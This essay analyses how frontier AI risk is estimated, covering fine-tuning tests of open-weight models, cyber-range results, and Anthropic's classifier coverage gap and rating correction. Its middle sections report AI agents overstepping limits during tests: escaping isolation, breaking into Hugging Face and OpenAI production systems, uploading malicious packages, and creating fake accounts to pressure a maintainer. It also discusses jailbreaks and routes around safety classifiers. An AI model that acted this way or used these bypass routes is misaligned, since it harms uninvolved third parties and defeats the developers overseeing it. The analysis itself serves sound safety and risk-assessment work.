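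Closed models have improved since then. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag test between August and November 2025. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a later OpenAI model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The model scored 68% on World-Class Biology, one of the tests SecureBio had used on gpt-oss. If open-weight models keep following closed ones with roughly the usual lag, a model could soon be very dangerous and still be "no better than the other open models".

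### Fine-tuning in later risk assessment

Few developers have copied OpenAI's approach. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, one from each of ten organizations. Only gpt-oss came with a test of what happens when someone tampers with the weights, so most of these models have no public figure for the risk from tampering. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and the data stop in October 2025.

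Nobody has settled how to run a worst-case test of an open-weight model. Besides fine-tuning the model, people can merge it with another, remove parts of it or compress it. Casper and colleagues say that a defense that holds against one kind of tampering can fail against others, and they are unsure which modifications a worst-case estimate should include. Results also depend on the training data and settings, and trying every combination would cost too much.

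Defenses built into the weights do not yet offer much protection against hostile fine-tuning. In tests by outside teams, the best have resisted several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. Even a model that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data could be harder.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The methods it names include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time. Developers also agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk they are assessing, and to test the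 model in the setting where they expect people to use it.

For open weights, this standard seems to rule out relying on refusal rates, since the relevant misuse actors can retrain the model. OpenAI's study would probably meet the standard for the attacker it described. But a developer still has to decide which actors are relevant, and METR's start-up is hard to classify because it isn't misusing anything. A developer could match the abilities of every attacker it had listed and still miss the retrained copy that one of them downloads. Matching attackers' abilities on the day of release also provides little evidence about what attackers could do two years later.

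### Do worst-case tests overstate the danger?

One could object that hardly any real attacker resembles the one in OpenAI's study. The High capability threshold is defined by what a novice could do with the model, and a novice doesn't have a budget in the millions or a team that knows how to train models. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. On this view, the fine-tuned models' scores reflect a threat that barely exists, and a developer who acts on them will hold back useful models for no good reason.

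A typical misuser of gpt-oss gets less out of it than OpenAI's researchers did, and an estimate of the risk should reflect that, but a bound has to cover capable attackers too. Novices also don't need to do the training themselves, because with open weights one skilled person can publish a retrained copy for everyone else to download. Removing refusals made the biggest difference in the biology results, and people already make and share thousands of models with this change.

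Some people also retrain models to do harm. Casper and colleagues cite research identifying open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and report that modified image models have become the most common tool for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show that anyone is retraining models for work on biological weapons, which takes much scarcer skills and data.

OpenAI's fine-tuned model scored below the High threshold, and that conclusion holds even if the test overstated what attackers could do. The objection would have mattered more if the model had scored above the threshold. OpenAI would then have needed to know how many attackers could do what its researchers did, and the study had no data on that.

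## Cyberattack tests and the environments they ran in

On the simulated computer networks in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, every model scored zero unless it got hints. About sixteen months later, two newer OpenAI models broke into a simulated network that British government experts had tried to make secure, succeeding in every run they completed. Models improved a great deal in between, but scores on such networks also depend on settings the tester chooses, and a real attacker can choose different ones.

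### What a tester chooses

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test AI models. AISI has experts build the machines, services and weaknesses, and arrange them so that an attacker must finish each stage before starting the next. The attack begins where the attacker first has access to the network. AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, but Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

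The tester chooses the model's tools, including any internet access, and supplies the scaffolding, which is the program that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of its commands. The computing budget is usually a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so reporting the average run can give a very different impression from reporting the best one.

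Tests also vary in the model's starting access and the defenses it faces. The model may start outside the network, inside it, or inside it with a working password. The network may have no active defense, only automated software, or people who investigate alerts and lock intruders out. The developer's own safeguards can be on or off. Testers usually want them off because they are measuring what the model can do, which may be much more than the safeguards allow.

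### Larger budgets for the same model

In 2025, changing the test setup didn't seem to matter much. None of the extra methods OpenAI tried on gpt-oss raised its cybersecurity scores by more than four points. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the computing budget, at least, does matter. When AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges with a cap of 100 million tokens, the model's results kept improving up to the cap, and AISI expected further improvement beyond it. The score at the cap is therefore only a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

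Working with the security company Irregular, AISI concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI later reported that raising this budget changes the difficulty of tasks a model can solve and how fast models seem to be improving.

A token cap can also distort estimates of how fast capabilities are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means how long the tasks take human experts. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The newer estimate assumed a cap of 2.5 million tokens. If recent models use a large budget better than older ones did, a fixed cap hides part of the improvement, and the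 true doubling time is shorter than 4.7 months.

Such caps don't reflect what an attacker could afford. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, one range test with 100 million tokens costs between about $1 and $85, depending on the model.

A range can also fail to measure an ability if the model must first get past another obstacle. Mythos Preview initially failed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, which tests attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. Because the model had changed, this success can't be attributed to the budget, but a limit on "Mythos Preview" inferred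 from the first result would have been wrong for the newer version, which had the same name.

### The Zero Energy results

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. The models' only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research section.

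AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome, and news reports add the number of runs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

One other run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the results are solid for the conditions tested. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

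The budget mattered here as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in AISI's February trend estimate. Even its fastest run cost about $50, which at the same price per token means roughly 22 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, the model would presumably have solved the range in none of its twelve runs. (AISI applied that cap to separate, shorter tasks and never proposed it for a range.)

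### Which conditions overstate the risk

AISI listed many ways in which the test differed from a real attack. They push in different directions:

| Condition in the test | Effect on an estimate of real-world risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguards off | Overstates | Public versions refuse most such requests |
| Nobody responding to alerts | Overstates | A security team might have stopped an attack that took many hours |
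| Start further inside than intended | Overstates | Most attackers have to get in first |
| Some Windows protections off | Overstates | Networks that use them are harder to attack |
| No security updates from September 2026 on | Overstates for organizations that update quickly | Known flaws stayed open |
| Narrow goal | Overstates | Administrator control is not yet damage |
| Internet off | Understates | Attackers can look things up and download tools |
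| AISI's own scaffolding and budget, no human help | Understates | AISI says that improving any of these could raise the results |
| Strong security settings, no outdated machines, no real users | Understates | Many real networks have more weak points |
| No cloud services | Unclear | Most organizations use them, and the test says little about them |

A single condition can outweigh all the others, so counting the rows won't show which way the result errs. Three conditions seem most important.

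The extra starting access came from a setup error. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. The chance that an attack succeeds from outside is

P(full compromise) = P(getting in) × P(full compromise | already in),

and the test measured only the second factor. If an attacker could get into one network in ten, even a model that always succeeded from there would take over only one in ten. AISI plans to test both an inside and an outside start in the next version. The error is probably not the main reason for the result, though. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it still failed every time.

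The absence of defenders may matter more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks (100% against 94%) and on finding and exploiting flaws (100% against 85%), but scored about the same on evading detection (52% against 51%). If that holds more widely, the skill that Zero Energy tested least is also the one that improved least. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organizations have no such team, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

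OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement. A patient attacker could still keep trying to get a request through, but would also have to get past OpenAI's account monitoring.

Testing with the safeguards off will not overstate the risk for long if open-weight models catch up, because their users can remove the safeguards themselves. Haigh expects open models with comparable hacking ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag by four to six months. That forecast could be too early, since AISI cautioned that an earlier measurement of the gap did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability. Still, anyone who discounts the Zero Energy result because the safeguards were off should say how long they expect that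 discount to apply.

Much of the disagreement about how to read these results is about what "hardened" means. OpenAI calls a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were at the lower "High" level. AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished. Irregular reported that the same model had no success against "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be true, because Zero Energy had some protections switched off and nobody monitoring it. Either finding, quoted without its test conditions, would mislead someone deciding whether their own company is safe.

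AISI correctly treats the results as a minimum for what the models can do, but that does not make them a minimum for risk. A risk estimate would need to include how often attackers obtain an unguarded model, how often they break into their targets, and how often defenders stop them. The test held all three fixed.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A test like this also assumes that the attack stays inside the simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and was relying instead on isolation, which was supposed to prevent the agents from having uncontrolled access to the internet.

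According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began getting past these controls on July 8. Some inferred that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, might hold solutions to their test problems. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the company's live systems, ran their own code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including a large file from one user's account. The incident involved other companies' services to a lesser extent. OpenAI reported no effect on its own products or customers' data.

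Hugging Face announced a security breach on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI started to suspect its own agents on July 20, after alerts about separate activity inside its network. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents got out and nine since they began breaking in.

In late May, an internal team had already seen agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The agents got out again the next day through a previously unknown weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight,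 it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Isolation was the deployment condition D, and by July 7 it had failed at least once. An analyst could no longer treat P(not D) as negligible just because engineers had fixed the known flaws. Reactor analysts learned a similar lesson about cable separation from the Browns Ferry fire, although that plant had broken its own design rule, while OpenAI's controls had flaws that its staff did not know about.

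Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine only July 7 to July 13 in their outside review of the incident. Their 91-page analysis therefore excludes the earlier signs and OpenAI's slow discovery of the breach. This period was reasonable for studying how the agents behaved, but it is too short to show how reliable OpenAI's isolation was over the whole summer.

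The incident is also unusual evidence about the agents' ability because the target was a real company. Each run on Zero Energy counted separately, but at OpenAI, agents in different runs left each other messages on an internal service and shared passwords, tools and results, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. Multiplying the failure rates of separate runs would have greatly underestimated what the agents could do together.

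GPT-5.6 Sol had a secondary role in the intrusion, but one agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating a method another agent had already used. The same model never solved Zero Energy, a hard range. Failure on a hard range is therefore a poor upper bound on what a model can do to a real organization, especially when it can copy a stronger model's methods.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

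Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In September, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behavior.

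Simulated tests are harder to interpret because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack things it would leave alone if it believed they were real. The test would then make the model look more dangerous than it is. The same belief also makes the test more dangerous to run if the simulation turns out to be connected to the outside world.

AISI's own incident involved a different assumption, that agents given internet access would use it for the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute provided this access deliberately, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the task. According to the institute's later investigation, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure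 its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

When AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. An explicit rule seems to have worked better on another model. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports on simulations in which AISI gave GPT-6 Astra different instructions. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention using the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it, so one sentence changed the rate by a factor of about thirty. Any single figure for how often this model oversteps therefore depends on the instructions it was given, which are easy to leave out when quoting the figure.

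A sandbox that was harder to escape would have helped OpenAI, but not Anthropic, where internet access was already open, or AISI, which had opened it deliberately. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed their design. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access, which is safer but removes a tool that attackers have, so a better contained test is more likely to understate what a model can do.

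### Tests as deployments

OpenAI's report says that the settings in the July tests were "not reflective" of its production environments, since the models lacked the safeguards, instructions and automatic review that customers' versions have, and that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. This is a good reason not to conclude that ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol could have caused the same breach by accident. It also means that an assessment of the released product leaves out settings like those in the July tests.

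A test is also a deployment, because the model runs on real computers, takes actions over hours or days and can affect people who never agreed to take part if isolation fails. Cyber tests are close to the worst setting available, because testers give a capable model hacking tools and a goal that requires an attack, then remove the safeguards. If P(C | D) describes the released product, every such test falls under "not D". The developer deliberately turns off the safeguards in every one of these tests, whereas in the earlier example they failed by chance in 1% of sessions.

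The research prototype did most of the damage, and an assessment that starts when a company prepares a release would not have covered it. A bound on the risk from released products therefore leaves out internal use and testing. The two risks may even move in opposite directions, because more thorough testing before release should make the product safer but also means that a powerful model runs for more hours without its usual safeguards. Testing is still necessary, since without it the developer would not know what it was about to release, but the risk from internal use and testing needs a separate estimate.

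California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to cover developing and using a frontier model as well as deploying it. Some practices have also changed. OpenAI says that it monitored GPT-6 Astra's full sequences of actions, including its written reasoning, and that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone could use it internally. In October 2026, US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing test environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

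These incidents don't provide a reliable failure rate for isolation, because the developers have not published a common count of comparable tests in which nothing escaped. The known failures are probably also an undercount. OpenAI linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own testing only after Hugging Face had detected and publicly disclosed it, and the discovery might have taken longer with a less watchful victim.

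### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe by SB 53's definition or Anthropic's. OpenAI's report describes stolen data, compromised servers and extensive cleanup work. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and OpenAI describes their actions as a byproduct of trying to solve it. An agent trying to cause harm might have done much more with the same access, but the incident provides no evidence about how likely a model is to try.

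The incidents change one factor in the calculation. Suppose an analyst in early 2026 had put the yearly chance that a test escapes at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 (both numbers are invented), for a combined chance of 1 in 10 million. After the summer, the chance of an escape has to be close to 1, which raises the combined chance to about 1 in 10,000, although nobody has learned anything alarming about the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe.

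The second number is much harder to estimate. If we count OpenAI's incident, Anthropic's four and AISI's one as six escapes without a catastrophe, the record alone is compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of catastrophe as high as 39% per escape. Hardly anyone believes it is that high, for general reasons such as how difficult it is to turn access to a company's servers into mass harm, and how quickly victims notice. Those reasons were fairly strong for the models of summer 2026, but they will be weaker for models that are better at hiding, or for targets such as a hospital network or a power grid.

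When reactor analysts studied near misses, they could at least start from a diagram of the plant. Analyzing these escapes the same way would require a model of what agents do after they escape, including how their goals affect which systems they target next.

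## Anthropic's 2026 estimate of chemical and biological risk and its correction

OpenAI and AISI deliberately switched safeguards off for their cyber tests. The chemical and biological weapons risk rating that Anthropic published in February 2026 instead relied on blocking classifiers, but those classifiers had never run on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic corrected the rating six months later.

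### The February argument

Anthropic asked whether individuals or small groups with modest resources could use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated both the marginal and the absolute risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". It focused on diseases that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic thought a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, giving the authorities a chance to step in.

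Anthropic argued that even full access to its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would not help an attacker much. It couldn't argue this for its stronger models because it was very unsure whether they could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon. The low risk rating for these models therefore depended on safeguards.

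The classifiers were the main safeguard. Refusals alone would not be enough, because anyone can look up "universal" jailbreaks, which get most models to answer almost any question in a field. Anthropic offered outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak that beat its classifiers, and more than 100 people a month were trying. It had predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak of this kind would be available on 10–20% of days, or less. By February it knew of none from more than six months, so the upper end of that prediction looks too pessimistic. However, Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that hackers reported privately.

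The argument also relied on Anthropic's expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is slow and complicated. A jailbreak that works for only one afternoon, or that makes the model's answers worse, would then be of little use. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. It was less confident in its safeguards against that, although the classifiers also try to block short requests.

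In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thinks a single conversation could help an attacker a lot, because the attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. This seems more likely for someone with laboratory training than for a complete novice.

Some customers have legitimate reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic vetted these customers by hand and exempted them. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. The classifiers were also not required for Claude Gov, a version of Claude on classified US government networks, where every user has a security clearance.

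Anthropic then went through other ways an attacker might get lasting help, all of which it considered less likely than using a public jailbreak:

- The attacker could find a secret jailbreak or buy one. Extensive testing had turned up only a limited number, and most seemed to make the model less capable.
- The attacker could pass the vetting for an exemption, or steal an exempt customer's API key, a code that lets a program use the model. Anthropic called this "unlikely, though not implausible" and watched for leaked keys.
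- The attacker could steal the model's weights, which the company thought very hard for most attackers.
- The attacker could ask a series of innocent-looking questions. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to limit what this would reveal.

It redacted one more route from the public version. None of the published routes involved getting a job with access to the models.

### Where the classifiers were supposed to run

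In a footnote, Anthropic said it would consider a classifier failure that led a model to answer harmful questions somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected such failures to be rare. This treats a failure as a temporary outage, but a classifier can also never run in one place while running without interruption in another.

Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. It also took a periodic inventory of its deployed models. But test prompts can only expose a fault on a system that someone has thought to test, and only if that system handles the prompts the same way as the affected traffic.

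Anthropic also claimed a wider scope than its argument supported. It introduced the Risk Report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. But the safety standard it said it met for chemical and biological weapons covered only people who use its "product surfaces" or steal its weights. A contractor whom Anthropic pays to talk to a model fits neither description very well.

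### The August correction

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate models' answers or converse with the models to help improve them. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

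The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations, and finding them later required searching the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had screened the contractors. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that many vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want known weapons. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026. A red-teaming job, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model, would have been enough.

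Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low".

It also described a separate incident on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained an API key. Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get the key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. thezvi adds that the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

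In February, Anthropic had considered that someone might steal an API key from a trusted customer, but these contractors got theirs from a system it had not treated as a risk.

### A good classifier that is not running

Anthropic's mistake was about how much of its traffic the classifiers covered. Nothing in the correction shows that they were worse at recognizing dangerous requests than the company had thought. The hackers had tested the classifiers where they were running.

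A hypothetical example shows why coverage matters so much. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of the dangerous requests it screens, but 2% of requests never pass through it. About 3% of dangerous requests then get an answer, three times the classifier's own failure rate. Improving the classifier to stop 99.9% only lowers the total to 2.1%, because almost all the remaining failures are requests that bypass it.

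The gap gave a contractor almost everything Anthropic thought an attacker needed. It lasted eleven months, compared with the weeks or months in the February argument. It worked for any biological question, and because the user didn't need a jailbreak, the quality of the model's answers didn't suffer. It also covered about five times as many people as the exemptions for vetted users outside government.

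But an attacker would have had to know about the gap or find it by chance. Anthropic had not announced it, and hardly anyone looking for a biological weapon would think to apply for a job rating chatbot answers. This is probably the best reason to think the gap did little harm.

An assessment could treat the contractors as an excluded pathway or as a case where the deployment assumption fails, but Anthropic did neither. The hackers it paid to get past the classifiers could not have caught this, because Anthropic gave them accounts with the classifiers on. The regular test prompts would presumably have missed it too, unless someone had sent them with the internal flag. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had literally gone around them.

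The classifiers may also be somewhat weaker than the hackers' results suggested. thezvi reads the August report as showing that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what is possible.

### What the transcript review can establish

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every message that people had sent through the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. The figures in The Next Web break down like this:

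| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30 chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few of the conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

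The review is good evidence against widespread misuse. Its strength as evidence against a single careful attacker depends on what share of dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 would miss. If Sonnet 5 catches 90% of them, it would miss two independent ones only 1% of the time, so there was probably at most one. If it catches half, up to four could have gone undetected at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who disguised every question as routine biology might be even harder to catch.

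On the other hand, Anthropic's assumption that an attacker would need a lot of time strengthens the review, because dozens of conversations would have given Sonnet 5 dozens of chances to notice something. The same assumption is also the reason to find short conversations reassuring. If one session can be enough, both arguments are weaker. Even if it can't, someone could spread a long project over many short conversations, and the typical conversation length across 50,000 people is weak evidence about any one of them.

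The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. Anthropic thought that an attacker could have used a red-teaming job to get access, and that person's dangerous questions would look like ordinary work. Staff read 30 transcripts and found nothing bad. If they drew those from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, up to 34 of the rest could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. Reading all 378 would have taken little work compared with screening 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also set aside the 757 transcripts from its own teams, which assumes that no employee was misusing the models.

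Reading everything would not have settled what people intended. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity and found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts. The company could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm or were doing legitimate science. In the cases it described in detail, they were working scientists. If Anthropic can't tell in cases like these, it will sometimes be unable to tell what a contractor intends either.

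The review also covers only what happened, whereas a risk rating has to account for what could have happened. A company that wrongly assumed its laboratory was locked would have underestimated the chance of theft, even if it later found nothing missing. Anthropic can therefore consistently believe that nobody misused the gap and that its February rating was too low.

### Why other gaps became more likely

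Anthropic wrote that, because of this discovery, it now thinks it more likely that it has other unknown gaps of the same kind. The discovery is evidence about how well the company finds gaps, even though finding and fixing this one leaves one fewer.

Suppose the company starts out 80% confident that its checks are good (all numbers here are invented). Good checks would let a gap like this last eleven months only 5% of the time, while poor checks would let it last that long half the time. After seeing that a gap did last eleven months, the probability that the checks are poor rises from 20% to

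(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71%.

Fixing the gap removes one known problem, but the company still has less reason to believe there are no others. How far its confidence should fall depends on the invented numbers, but it should fall as long as poor checks are more likely than good ones to let a gap last. Only better checks, or a thorough search that finds nothing, would restore that confidence.

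Because of the logging failure, Anthropic would have received no alerts from the platforms while the flag was on, whatever people typed. The absence of alerts during those months is therefore not evidence of safety.

The API-key incident was a second failure in the same place, and the company learned of it from an outsider. thezvi points out that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic before anyone notices. In another example from the August report, nobody noticed for several generations of models that filters on training data were misconfigured.

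Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. Other companies also use contractors to rate answers, and some may have made the same mistake. Anthropic's rating of absolute risk assumes that every developer follows Anthropic's practices, so for the months before April 2026 it has to assume that they all made this mistake.

### Is one step the right correction?

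Anthropic raised its February rating one step, from "very low" to "low". It is hard to say whether that is the right amount because, as thezvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so a reader can't convert the change into a number.

Suppose the risk scale is logarithmic, with each step meaning ten times the risk, and an attacker using a model without classifiers is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one using a model with them. The gap alone would then justify one step if about 9% of would-be attackers found and used it. If only 1% did, the risk would roughly double, which is less than a third of a step. In early 2026, the planning trials gave some reason to think the models could not have helped much anyway. If so, the factor of 100 is too large and the gap matters less.

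Nine percent seems far too high for a gap that nobody outside had publicized. On these assumptions, the known gap requires less than a one-step change, and the rest of the step could roughly account for gaps that Anthropic has not found. That seems a reasonable correction, and thezvi also takes the new rating to suggest that there may be other errors. But a company that never says what its ratings mean could defend almost any change this way. Even rough numerical ranges would let readers ask how much of the change came from the contractors and how much from possible further gaps.

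Anthropic had also kept the original rating despite a big change in capability. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic thought this model could probably give people with basic training significant help toward a known weapon, but still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The more a model can help an attacker, the more the rating depends on the classifiers running everywhere, and that same month some contractors were using Mythos Preview without them.

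The correction has had little outside checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October 2026, covers only that section and leaves out chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an external review of the reports but had not done so for the August report when it came out.

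### Novel weapons

Anthropic assesses novel weapons separately, because an attacker might design something much worse than any past pandemic. In February it called this risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty", because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not help an already well-resourced group develop such a weapon. The argument did not depend on classifiers, and the only safeguard Anthropic listed was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities.

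That argument became harder to make within a few months. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" well-resourced attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the old threshold but do not meet the new one.

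The new wording has some justification, since "significantly help" could describe a good search engine. But a model can speed up a weapons program without replacing its experts. thezvi considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated that each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make a chemical or biological weapon, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

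The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400, and 1 in 50 per decade is a high probability for a catastrophe worse than COVID-19. thezvi thinks even the upper end is too low, partly because pathogens can escape by accident, and questions whether the chance of success is independent of how much AI helps. If it isn't, the estimate also needs an assumption about how the model is deployed. A program with access to Mythos 5 behind classifiers would have a lower chance of success than one with someone inside a contractor's office who could use a gap like the one Anthropic closed in April.

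## Theft of model weights as an excluded event

Anthropic could close the gap on its contractor platforms because the models were running on its own systems, but it could do nothing similar about a stolen model. A thief runs the copy on other computers, with no classifier to block answers, no logs for staff to review and no account to ban. The developer can't recall or repair the copy. An estimate of misuse that relies on these safeguards therefore holds only while nobody steals the weights.

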